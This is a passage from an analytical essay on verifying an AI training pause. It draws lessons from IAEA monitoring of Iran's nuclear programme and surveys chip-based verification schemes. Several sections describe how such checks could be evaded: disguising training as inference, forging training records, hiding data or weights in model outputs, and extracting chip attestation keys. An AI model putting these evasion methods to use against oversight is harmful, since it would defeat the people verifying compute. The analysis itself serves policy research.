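An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235 comes to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching it until the waste is no better than natural uranium takes about 350 SWU and yields 6.7 kg of weapon-grade material. Iran would have to make the other 21.1 kg from natural uranium. That takes about 193 SWU per kilogram, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, or about 4,060 SWU in all. The breakout time is therefore

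(350 + 4,060) SWU ÷ 4,550 SWU per year ≈ 0.97 years, or just under 12 months.

The same method shows how much each limit contributed.

| Starting stock | Centrifuges | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5,060 at 0.9 SWU a year | 4,410 SWU | 11.6 months |
| 1,240 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5,060 at 0.9 SWU a year | 1,460 SWU | 3.8 months |
| 1,240 kg of gas at 3.67% | 10,000 at 0.9 SWU a year | 1,460 SWU | 1.9 months |
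| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5,060 at 4.5 SWU a year | 4,410 SWU | 2.3 months |
| 49 kg of uranium at 60% | 5,060 at 0.9 SWU a year | 62 SWU | 5 days |

Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched gas, which is close to the third row. Halving the number of machines adds only two months, and cutting the stock adds nearly eight more. If the machines are five times as productive, which is within the range of outside estimates for Iran's later models, the year shrinks to ten weeks with the same stock.

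The last row is so short because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, and at 60% there is less than one.

These estimates ignore losses and the time needed to rearrange the cascades. Iran would also need to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon, which would probably take months.

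The negotiators restricted centrifuge research but did not stop it. Iran could test a few advanced models with uranium as long as it accumulated no enriched material, and it had to remix the enriched and depleted gas from its most advanced cascades. After eight and a half years it could test up to 30 machines each of two advanced types, the IR-6 and IR-8. It could also start manufacturing up to 200 of each type a year, at first without rotors, the parts that spin. Iran could model new designs on computers throughout, but it needed approval for a prototype. Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero from about the thirteenth year, which would leave other governments very little time to respond even if Iran had complied fully.

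### Following the uranium and the machines

IAEA inspectors work under a safeguards agreement with each state. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the routine. A state declares its nuclear facilities, and their operators keep accounts of all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors then check the accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories.

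Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would expose a large theft from a few of them. To catch someone taking a little from many containers, they measure a random sample more precisely. If one container in ten is short, a sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one short container (1 − 0.9^22), even in a very large store. The agency aims for a detection probability of at least 90% for the most sensitive material.

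Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The 2015 nuclear deal added electronic seals that reported their condition to inspectors, and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. Iran put its surplus centrifuges in a hall there, under constant monitoring, and could take them out only to replace broken ones.

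These measures cover declared sites, but Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran itself had all built secret facilities while inspectors were checking the declared ones. The deal therefore extended monitoring along the supply chain. The IAEA would track all uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. For 20 years it would count the rotor tubes and bellows that go into centrifuges and monitor the machines that make them. Iran also had to get approval for nuclear-related imports through a channel run by the UN Security Council, the one mechanism in the deal that Baker considers new. A secret plant would have needed ore and centrifuges that had escaped all these checks.

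If the agency suspected an undeclared site, it followed a set procedure:

1. It gave Iran the reasons for its concern and asked for an explanation. This step had no deadline.
2. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it requested access in writing. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on access or some other way of settling the matter.
3. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had 7 days to advise on what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, and the United States, its three European partners and the EU had five.
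4. Iran then had 3 days to comply.

Critics' complaint that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site is weak for uranium work, because uranium particles are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a Tehran workshop for months while it renovated the building, and they still found traces of enriched uranium. The complaint is stronger for work that needs no uranium. For example, Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosives, but it could move a computer out of a building in an afternoon. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that his agency had limited tools for checking that part of the deal.

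### What inspectors found

Sanctions relief began in January 2016, only after the IAEA had certified Iran's first steps. By then Iran had disposed of 98% of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stopped enrichment at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Over the next three years the agency reported that Iran was within its enrichment limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and then shipped the surplus abroad.

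Iran had been much less honest about its past. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse that documented a nuclear weapons programme from before 2004. Inspectors following leads about undeclared sites found man-made uranium particles at three of them, which Iran struggled to explain. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two sites under its standing safeguards powers, which require only a day's notice, and Iran refused until August. The particles were mainly evidence of old activities and did not show that Iran had broken the enrichment limits, but they made it harder to believe that Iran had declared everything.

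### From the American withdrawal to the end of 2026

The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and Iran kept to the limits for about another year. It then broke them one by one, mostly in the open. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed work at Fordow. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% in April. Inspectors reported each step promptly. Detection was good enough by Nitze's standard, but the deal's remaining members had no response that changed Iran's course.

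In February 2021 Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the sanctions ended. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA later concluded that it had lost its "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Inspectors still measured the uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer tell how many advanced centrifuges Iran had made or whether some had gone elsewhere.

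The missing centrifuges mattered more as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew. A single cascade of 170 centrifuges, each doing 4.5 SWU a year, could turn 49 kg of 60% uranium into enough material for a bomb in about a month. By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to 20%, according to agency estimates in Radio Farda's *آژانس*. The agency considers the 60% stock enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

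On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared sites since 2019. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*.

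The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to an agency report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. European governments had meanwhile triggered the return of UN sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China consider invalid.

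A new war broke out on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says that fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China both opposed the referral and have vetoes.

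The agency reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This lack of verification is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, but nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. By late November, talks between the United States and Iran were deadlocked. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, while Iran was willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but not to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

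Iran argues that the attacks created the gap in verification. In a letter described in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Araghchi pointed out that the first strikes came less than 24 hours after the board's resolution of June 2025, and suggested that the agency had given them political cover. That reading is contested, and Iran had been restricting inspections for years before the bombing. Still, the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe has become quite concrete. Declaring a site to inspectors could also reveal it to a hostile air force, so Iran now has more reason to hide whatever survived.

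### Missiles and regional forces

Donald Trump justified the withdrawal partly on the grounds that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran replied that its missiles had no such purpose and went on testing them.

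Critics had good reasons to worry. Sanctions relief gave Iran access to frozen assets. The US Treasury thought Iran could freely use a little over $50 billion of them, and some of that money could go to weapons or allied militias. Missiles also affect breakout directly. They are a likely way to deliver a bomb, and a country with many of them can deter others from interrupting a breakout, which makes a year's warning less useful.

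The Obama administration replied that it made sense to deal with nuclear warheads first, because they would make Iranian missiles far more dangerous. Iran saw its missiles as a substitute for a modern air force. Iraqi missiles had hit its cities in the 1980s, and its Arab neighbours were buying advanced American aircraft. Iran would probably have refused to give its missiles up or demanded more centrifuges in exchange. Russia and China had joined the sanctions over the nuclear programme and might not have supported sanctions for wider aims.

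Events since 2018 support the view of the nuclear deal's defenders that Iran would not have accepted broader limits. In May 2018, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands covering missiles and regional forces as well as enrichment, and the United States backed them with severe sanctions. Iran conceded none of them and expanded both its missile force and its enrichment. But the critics were right about the missiles' importance. Iran fired roughly 200 at Israel in October 2024 and more than 500 in June 2025.

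It seems that negotiators had to leave out Iran's missiles to get any deal in 2015. The omission was also one reason the deal lacked support in Washington, where a new president could abandon it without asking Congress. Trump also objected to the expiry dates and the inspections, so a missile limit might not have persuaded him to stay in the deal. Proof that Iran was complying did not address most of these objections.

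### Uranium and chips

Baker, who wrote his study mainly as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, examines how much of this experience could help verify rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips. He expresses "qualified optimism". The strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, though several weaker predecessors missed serious violations. But few states have tested the strongest systems. The IAEA gained wider powers to look for secret facilities in the 1990s, after its inspectors had overlooked an Iraqi weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. Baker also finds that the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Events since he wrote have also shown that good inspection methods are of no use once the host state stops admitting inspectors.

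Chips are easier to track than uranium in some ways. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium. Each chip can also carry a serial number, while uranium is often a gas or powder that inspectors can measure only approximately. Random sampling would work for both. Baker sketches a chip accounting system with several layers of checks.

A major difficulty in applying nuclear verification to AI is that chips, unlike uranium, carry no physical record of what people have done with them. An inspector who measures 60% enrichment knows that someone has broken a 3.67% limit, even if the logbooks are false, and stray particles can reveal an activity years later. A chip used for a month to train a forbidden model is the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI, and notes that nuclear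 inspectors have never had to verify what software a machine was running. He would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of their activity that nobody could alter unnoticed, but engineers would first have to make these secure and cheap enough.

The compute needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. Baker suggests that a treaty would ideally adjust its threshold as this happens. Better algorithms would shorten the response window even if the number of chips stayed the same, just as better centrifuges would for enrichment.

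A finished model resembles a stock of enriched uranium in that most of the work towards something more powerful may already be done. But giving up a model is much harder to verify. Inspectors could watch Iran dilute its uranium and measure the result, whereas a laboratory that deleted a model's weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

Baker argues that with enough preparation, each major obstacle to verifying AI rules would be no worse than one that states have overcome in some nuclear agreement. This counts against the claim that AI treaties are hopeless. However, states overcame these obstacles in different agreements, and a training pause might face them all at once. For example, inspectors under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design, but they did not have to do this inside thousands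 of commercial buildings.

He recommends starting with a limited system with the authority to expand. Safeguards grew this way over more than three decades, from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities and then to the search for secret ones. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA quickly began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. New powers that each state had to ratify took years longer, and many states still have not accepted them.

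## Telling training from ordinary use inside declared data centres

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and lets a rival's inspectors count them. The pause allows the site to run existing models for customers and ministries, but not to train new ones. To check this, inspectors have to find out what the chips have been computing, whereas at an enrichment plant they could measure the uranium. The owner has good reasons to hide most of what the chips compute, since it includes customers' questions and the models' weights.

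The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that a verification system might cover, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a model at inference time. Verifying a training pause requires fewer of them, because inspectors would not have to know what people were asking the models. But the owner would have to keep proving that none of the chips had been used for training.

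### What pre-training looks like from outside

In pre-training, thousands of chips train one model together. Each chip calculates corrections to the model's weights from its share of a batch of text. The chips then combine their corrections and update the weights before starting the next batch, usually within a minute. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each update involves about two terabytes of corrections. In inference, a group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests without exchanging data with other groups, so the site's network carries much less data.

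The contents of the chips' memory also differ. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes for each weight, because it stores copies of the weight at two levels of precision, along with the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Inference needs only one or two bytes per weight. A trillion-weight model therefore fills the memory of about 200 H100s during training and 13 to 25 during inference. But an inspector would learn little from knowing only how full the memory was, because a busy inference service fills the remaining space with cached data from its users' conversations.

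A pre-training run also keeps its chips at nearly full load for weeks, with brief dips when it saves a checkpoint, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the working day. Inspectors with a power meter and a record of network traffic could probably recognise an ordinary pre-training run from these signs.

Someone who wanted to hide a training run could make it look less like one. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before they exchange results. It cut communication about 500-fold. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such methods can make each location's traffic and computing indistinguishable from work unrelated to AI. That is a strong claim, since most public demonstrations have used models much smaller than those at the frontier. Even so, inspectors should not treat light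 traffic as proof that no frontier training is under way.

Inference has been changing as well. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each text fragment. *Beyond Training* argues that this reduces the traffic per request, making the use of a very large model look more like routine use of a small one. But it can also increase traffic, because operators often spread the experts over dozens of chips, which then have to exchange data constantly. So the traffic patterns inspectors learn to recognise might be unreliable a year later.

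### Why reinforcement learning is harder to spot

In reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each task and the training program learns from one of them. By the rule of thumb for a model with N weights, generating the four attempts takes 8N FLOP for every fragment that the program learns from, and learning from it takes 6N. The difference in chip time is greater, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If generation reaches 10% of a chip's peak speed and learning reaches 40%, the shares are

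generation: 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 units of chip time

learning: 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 units of chip time.

In this invented but fairly typical case, 84% of the chip time goes to work whose power use is hard to distinguish from that of answering customers. The chips that generate attempts don't need to be in the same building as the chips that train the model on them.

This matters more than it did a few years ago. If the estimate Qian cites for the growth of post-training is right, most of the activity a pause has to stop now resembles activity it has to allow. *The Closing Window* (2026), which catalogues developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, rates distributed training as "difficult" and new paradigms and inference scaling as "almost impossible". Governments could still switch the chips off, but they would also lose the benefits of existing models.

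A reinforcement learning run still leaves two signs. First, the model's attempts at tasks go to a scoring program inside the company, whereas answers to customers leave the data centre. Second, the weights change, and the chips that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the model after every few updates. An inspector who could see the weights would therefore notice within hours that they no longer matched those of the declared model.

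### Snapshots, records and samples

In 2023 a Harvard researcher, Yonadav Shavit, worked out how inspectors might use the weights as evidence without reading them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, was concerned with rules on large training runs in general, and most later proposals build on some part of his scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works as follows:

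1. At random moments, firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, freezes the chip briefly and copies the piece of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would be practically impossible to produce from different data. The chip stores the hash and the owner keeps the copy.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with its settings, its data in the order the model saw them, and regular checkpoints of the weights.
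3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a training record that explains where they came from. Inspectors test the record by repeating parts of the training.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load a permitted model into memory just before it. Inspectors have to examine the chips physically because, as Shavit concedes, anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip, and he expects inspectors to notice the damage. A country that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

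Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a few segments. They would load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data for a set number of steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. They would accept a small difference, since chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the two would never match exactly. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides had checked and that had no outside connection. The owner would first hand over only hashes of its records, then load the real data inside the cluster, where inspectors could test it but not take it away.

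How many chips must the inspectors sample? If k of the owner's N chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors choose n chips at random, then

chance of picking at least one of them = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

One of Shavit's examples is a hypothetical model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At an H100's peak speed, that takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, k/N is 0.00314, and inspectors need 732 samples over the year for a 90% chance of picking one of the 314:

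1 − (1 − 0.00314)^732 ≈ 0.90.

Shavit allows for the possibility that a chip took part in a training run but logged nothing. He assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of logging at least one within a month (1 − e^−3). Multiplying k/N by 0.95 raises the number of samples needed to 771. That number falls steeply as training runs get larger.

| Size of the forbidden run | Samples a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Samples a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
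|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

He also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end would take about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

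These figures suit pre-training better than short bursts of post-training. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for three days to improve an existing model. Each of those 1,000 chips has only a 26% chance of logging a snapshot in that time (1 − e^−0.3), so inspectors would need nearly 900 samples for a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the training. More frequent snapshots would help, but each one interrupts the chip and may delay all the others working in step with it.

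The weakest part of the scheme is the training record. Jia and colleagues proposed a method for checking such records in 2021, and other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed. An owner hiding a run would be better placed to forge a record than those researchers were, since it would know the true record and might be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run had cost. Shavit suggests making the owner commit to its training data before it can know when the chips will take their snapshots. But this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during the run.

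A complete pause would avoid most of these problems. If no training were allowed, every snapshot should match a model that the owner had before the pause, and there would be no new training records to forge. Shavit mentions inference as one of the more straightforward cases. The problems would return if the pause exempted post-training for safety, because each permitted run would need a training record.

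Two gaps would remain even under a complete pause. The first is that scientists use the same chips for other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish a chip doing this work from one that was training but logging nothing. He would therefore exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only those the owner agrees to have monitored. The second is that hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

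### Six layers of checking

Two years later, several people who had worked on these ideas, including Mauricio Baker, who wrote the study of nuclear verification, tried to reduce the dependence on any one mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides the task into confirming that the declared work is what the owner claims and confirming that there is no undeclared work, either on the chips at known sites or at hidden sites. It then proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole task.

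| Layer | What it could catch | Main weak point | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Software or models that differ from the declared ones | The inspectors may not trust whoever designed or made the chip, and insecure chips may need replacing | Simple versions are common; versions that could withstand a state are not ready |
| Network taps between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Engineers still have to develop suitable taps and ways to analyse the data |
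| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared jobs cannot account for | Owners might invent jobs that pass the tests | Needs research, sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully | Could start soon |
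| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepted messages or hacking reveal | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check | States already do it |

The network tap copies the data passing between chips. If the owner declares that a group of chips is serving a particular model, the copied traffic should fit that claim, and the corrections that chips exchange during training would not. Inspectors can also check the declared jobs against the sensors' power readings. They repeat a sample of the jobs to confirm that they are real, add up how much computing all the declared jobs would need, and compare the total with an estimate, based on the power readings, of how much the chips have done. If the jobs account for only 70% of that estimate, the owner has to explain the rest.

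The bookkeeping depends on estimates of how much power a given job will use and the best speed chips can reach on it. Baker and colleagues list predicting these as an open problem. If inspectors' estimates can be off by 10%, an owner with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, and an owner with a million could hide the work of 100,000, enough for a frontier training run. The margin of error therefore has to shrink as data centres grow.

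Having several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Six independent layers, each with a 30% chance of exposing a violation, would together have an 88% chance, the same as the six monthly searches in the earlier example. But three of the layers depend on people, and a government that can frighten employees weakens at least two of them at once. If those three always succeed or fail together, they count as one layer and the chance drops to 76% (1 − 0.7^4). Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems right for the technical layers but optimistic for the rest, at least in a country that treats talking to foreigners as treason.

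Their system covers jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. A pre-training run easily meets that description, but a shorter run that adds one dangerous skill to an existing model might not.

They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect owners to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues similarly estimated that verifiable rules for data centres would take about five years of serious work. Both groups were assessing designs, and few of the devices existed when they wrote.

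### What attestation and recomputation can do so far

Technical work in 2026 mostly follows two approaches. One is attestation, in which a chip signs a description of the software it has started, using a secret key that the manufacturer put into it. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, mainly to assure companies renting chips that nobody else is reading their data. Lucid Computing, a start-up, builds on such features to check where chips are and what they are running.

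Attestation was designed to guard against careless or curious owners, and a hostile government is much harder to guard against. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the processor's attestation keys. With those keys they could also undermine Nvidia's protections, which rely partly on the processor. The attack requires access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre has, so Shavit's insistence on examining the chips by hand looks well founded.

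The other approach is recomputation. Inspectors take a random sample of a data centre's answers, run the declared model on the same questions and check whether the answers match. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is among those working on this. A language model normally chooses each fragment of text partly by chance, so the operator has to record the random numbers the model used. Even then, small rounding differences can occasionally change a word.

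Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues showed in *DiFR* (2025) that inspectors can check a model's answers despite the rounding. They compared each fragment with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen using the same random numbers. Within 300 fragments, they could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. Secretly substituting a newly trained model would presumably change the answers more than that. Inspectors could check a sample instead of every answer. If 1% of a site's answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

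But honest answers do not show that the chips did nothing else. A site could serve the declared model perfectly and train another in its spare time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* therefore asks how tight the checks on inference would have to be before they slowed training substantially, and concludes that with today's algorithms a system would need at least one of these:

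- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or a similar proof for their memory;
- wiping of the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a half-trained model cannot survive;
- recomputation strict enough to reduce the capacity for hidden messages in the outputs below 0.01%.

The last condition concerns the connections between chips. If inspectors let a group of chips send out only answers to users, anyone secretly training a model on them would have to hide the training corrections in those answers, for example by choosing one harmless synonym rather than another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, tests a defence against a similar trick, in which a thief hides a model's weights in its answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, the defence cut the hidden information to less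 than 0.5%, which would slow the thief more than 200-fold. That is impressive for preventing theft, but if this percentage is comparable to the limit needed to slow training, the defence is fifty times too loose for that purpose.

Even the 95% condition leaves room for large-scale cheating. For an owner with a million H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% is 50,000 chips, which equals the larger hidden stock in the earlier example and is enough for a big training run within a two-year pause. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* reports that no known prototype meets any of the three conditions.

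People who disagree about treaties agree that the technology to verify a pause with confidence does not yet exist. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expects that an AI disaster will one day drive the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate an emergency halt, but he thinks today's technology could not confirm a Chinese halt with confidence (Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending inspectors into the companies rather than waiting for the technology.

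### Chips that can only run models

Monitoring would be simpler if the chips were physically unable to train models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday of Berkeley, have summarised it for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (English version in Mint). Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would retire the older chips as the new ones became available.

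To train a model, a chip must calculate corrections by working backwards through the model, change the model's weights, and exchange large amounts of data with other chips. An inference-only chip would be unable to do some of these things, or would do them so slowly that using thousands of chips would not help. The philosopher Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety tests.

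The most extreme design builds one model permanently into the silicon. *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 text fragments a second for a single user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, on a card that draws about 200 watts. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips.

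Even the HC1 allows small changes to its model, because it has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 numbers, less than 1% of the block. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it into the chip. The adapter would probably not turn a small model into a frontier one, but it could make a capable model better at a particular task, so a strict pause would need to control adapters as well.

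Other inference chips are less restrictive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips from Groq and Amazon, as well as Sohu, from the start-up Etched. It warns that owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, and cites a blog post about doing this with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training, and well-funded engineers would try to overcome the limits. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible, within one to four years.

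Inference-only chips would help in checking a pause because inspectors could test a physical property once, instead of constantly watching general-purpose chips. They could study the design, visit the factory and test a random sample of chips. They would still need to confirm that the finished chips matched the approved design and contained nothing extra, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

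Reinforcement learning complicates this too, because inference-only chips are very good at generating attempts, which took 84% of the chip time in the earlier example. If these chips run any weights their owner loads, a training run that would have taken 100,000 general-purpose chips might need only about 16,000, with inference-only chips doing the rest. Holliday's restriction to approved models would prevent most of this, because the model changes as it learns and the chips would not run the new versions. For a pause on frontier AI, this may be the more important of the two restrictions.

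### Old chips and a ten-year pause

Eichengreen and colleagues think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The statistician William Fithian estimates that Astra's training took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. He compares hiding a run of that size to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the *Mona Lisa*. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

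The estimate depends heavily on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, matching Astra in the same number of months would take about 550 chips after five years instead of 100,000, and three after ten. If halving took two years, the figures would be about 17,700 chips after five years and 3,100 after ten. A pause would probably slow efficiency gains by preventing large experiments, and a cheater would want something better than Astra, which would take more chips. Still, ten years seems plausible only if efficiency improves much more slowly.

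The supply chain gives the plan its best chance. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes, according to Mint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips use. Fithian says China has come closest to building its own supply chain but still needs foreign components. He thinks either power would find it very hard to build a complete one secretly, though easier to build one openly after rejecting the pause.

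None of this controls the chips that already exist. *The Closing Window* says that tracking new production is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be slow. If 10% failed each year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Governments would therefore have to find the chips (the subject of the next section) and either destroy them or monitor them until replacements arrived. Fithian accepts that the plan needs this interim stage and says the tools for it "are still being developed". So the hardwired pause needs conventional monitoring to work during its first years, when the number of training-capable chips in circulation is highest.

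For a short emergency pause, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. This needs no new chips, and customers could confirm receiving a service. But the paper proposes this as a domestic stopgap for American companies. A foreign government could invent customers, so inspectors would again have to check whether the answers accounted for all the computing.

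### Replacement costs and exceptions for science

The owners of today's chips would lose a great deal of money. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, not counting new servers and buildings. Model-specific chips have sold poorly because companies replace their models so often, and Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would remove this drawback. A chip might then earn money for many years with the same model. Eichengreen and colleagues also expect companies with approved models to gain a privileged monopoly unless governments regulated their prices.

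Building a model's weights into a chip's circuitry would also make the model's faults permanent. If researchers discovered a way to make the model help with cyberattacks, the owner could filter its answers or add an adapter but could not retrain it. A chip that loads its weights from memory would allow repairs, but someone would have to approve the repaired model and confirm that it had not become more capable in other ways.

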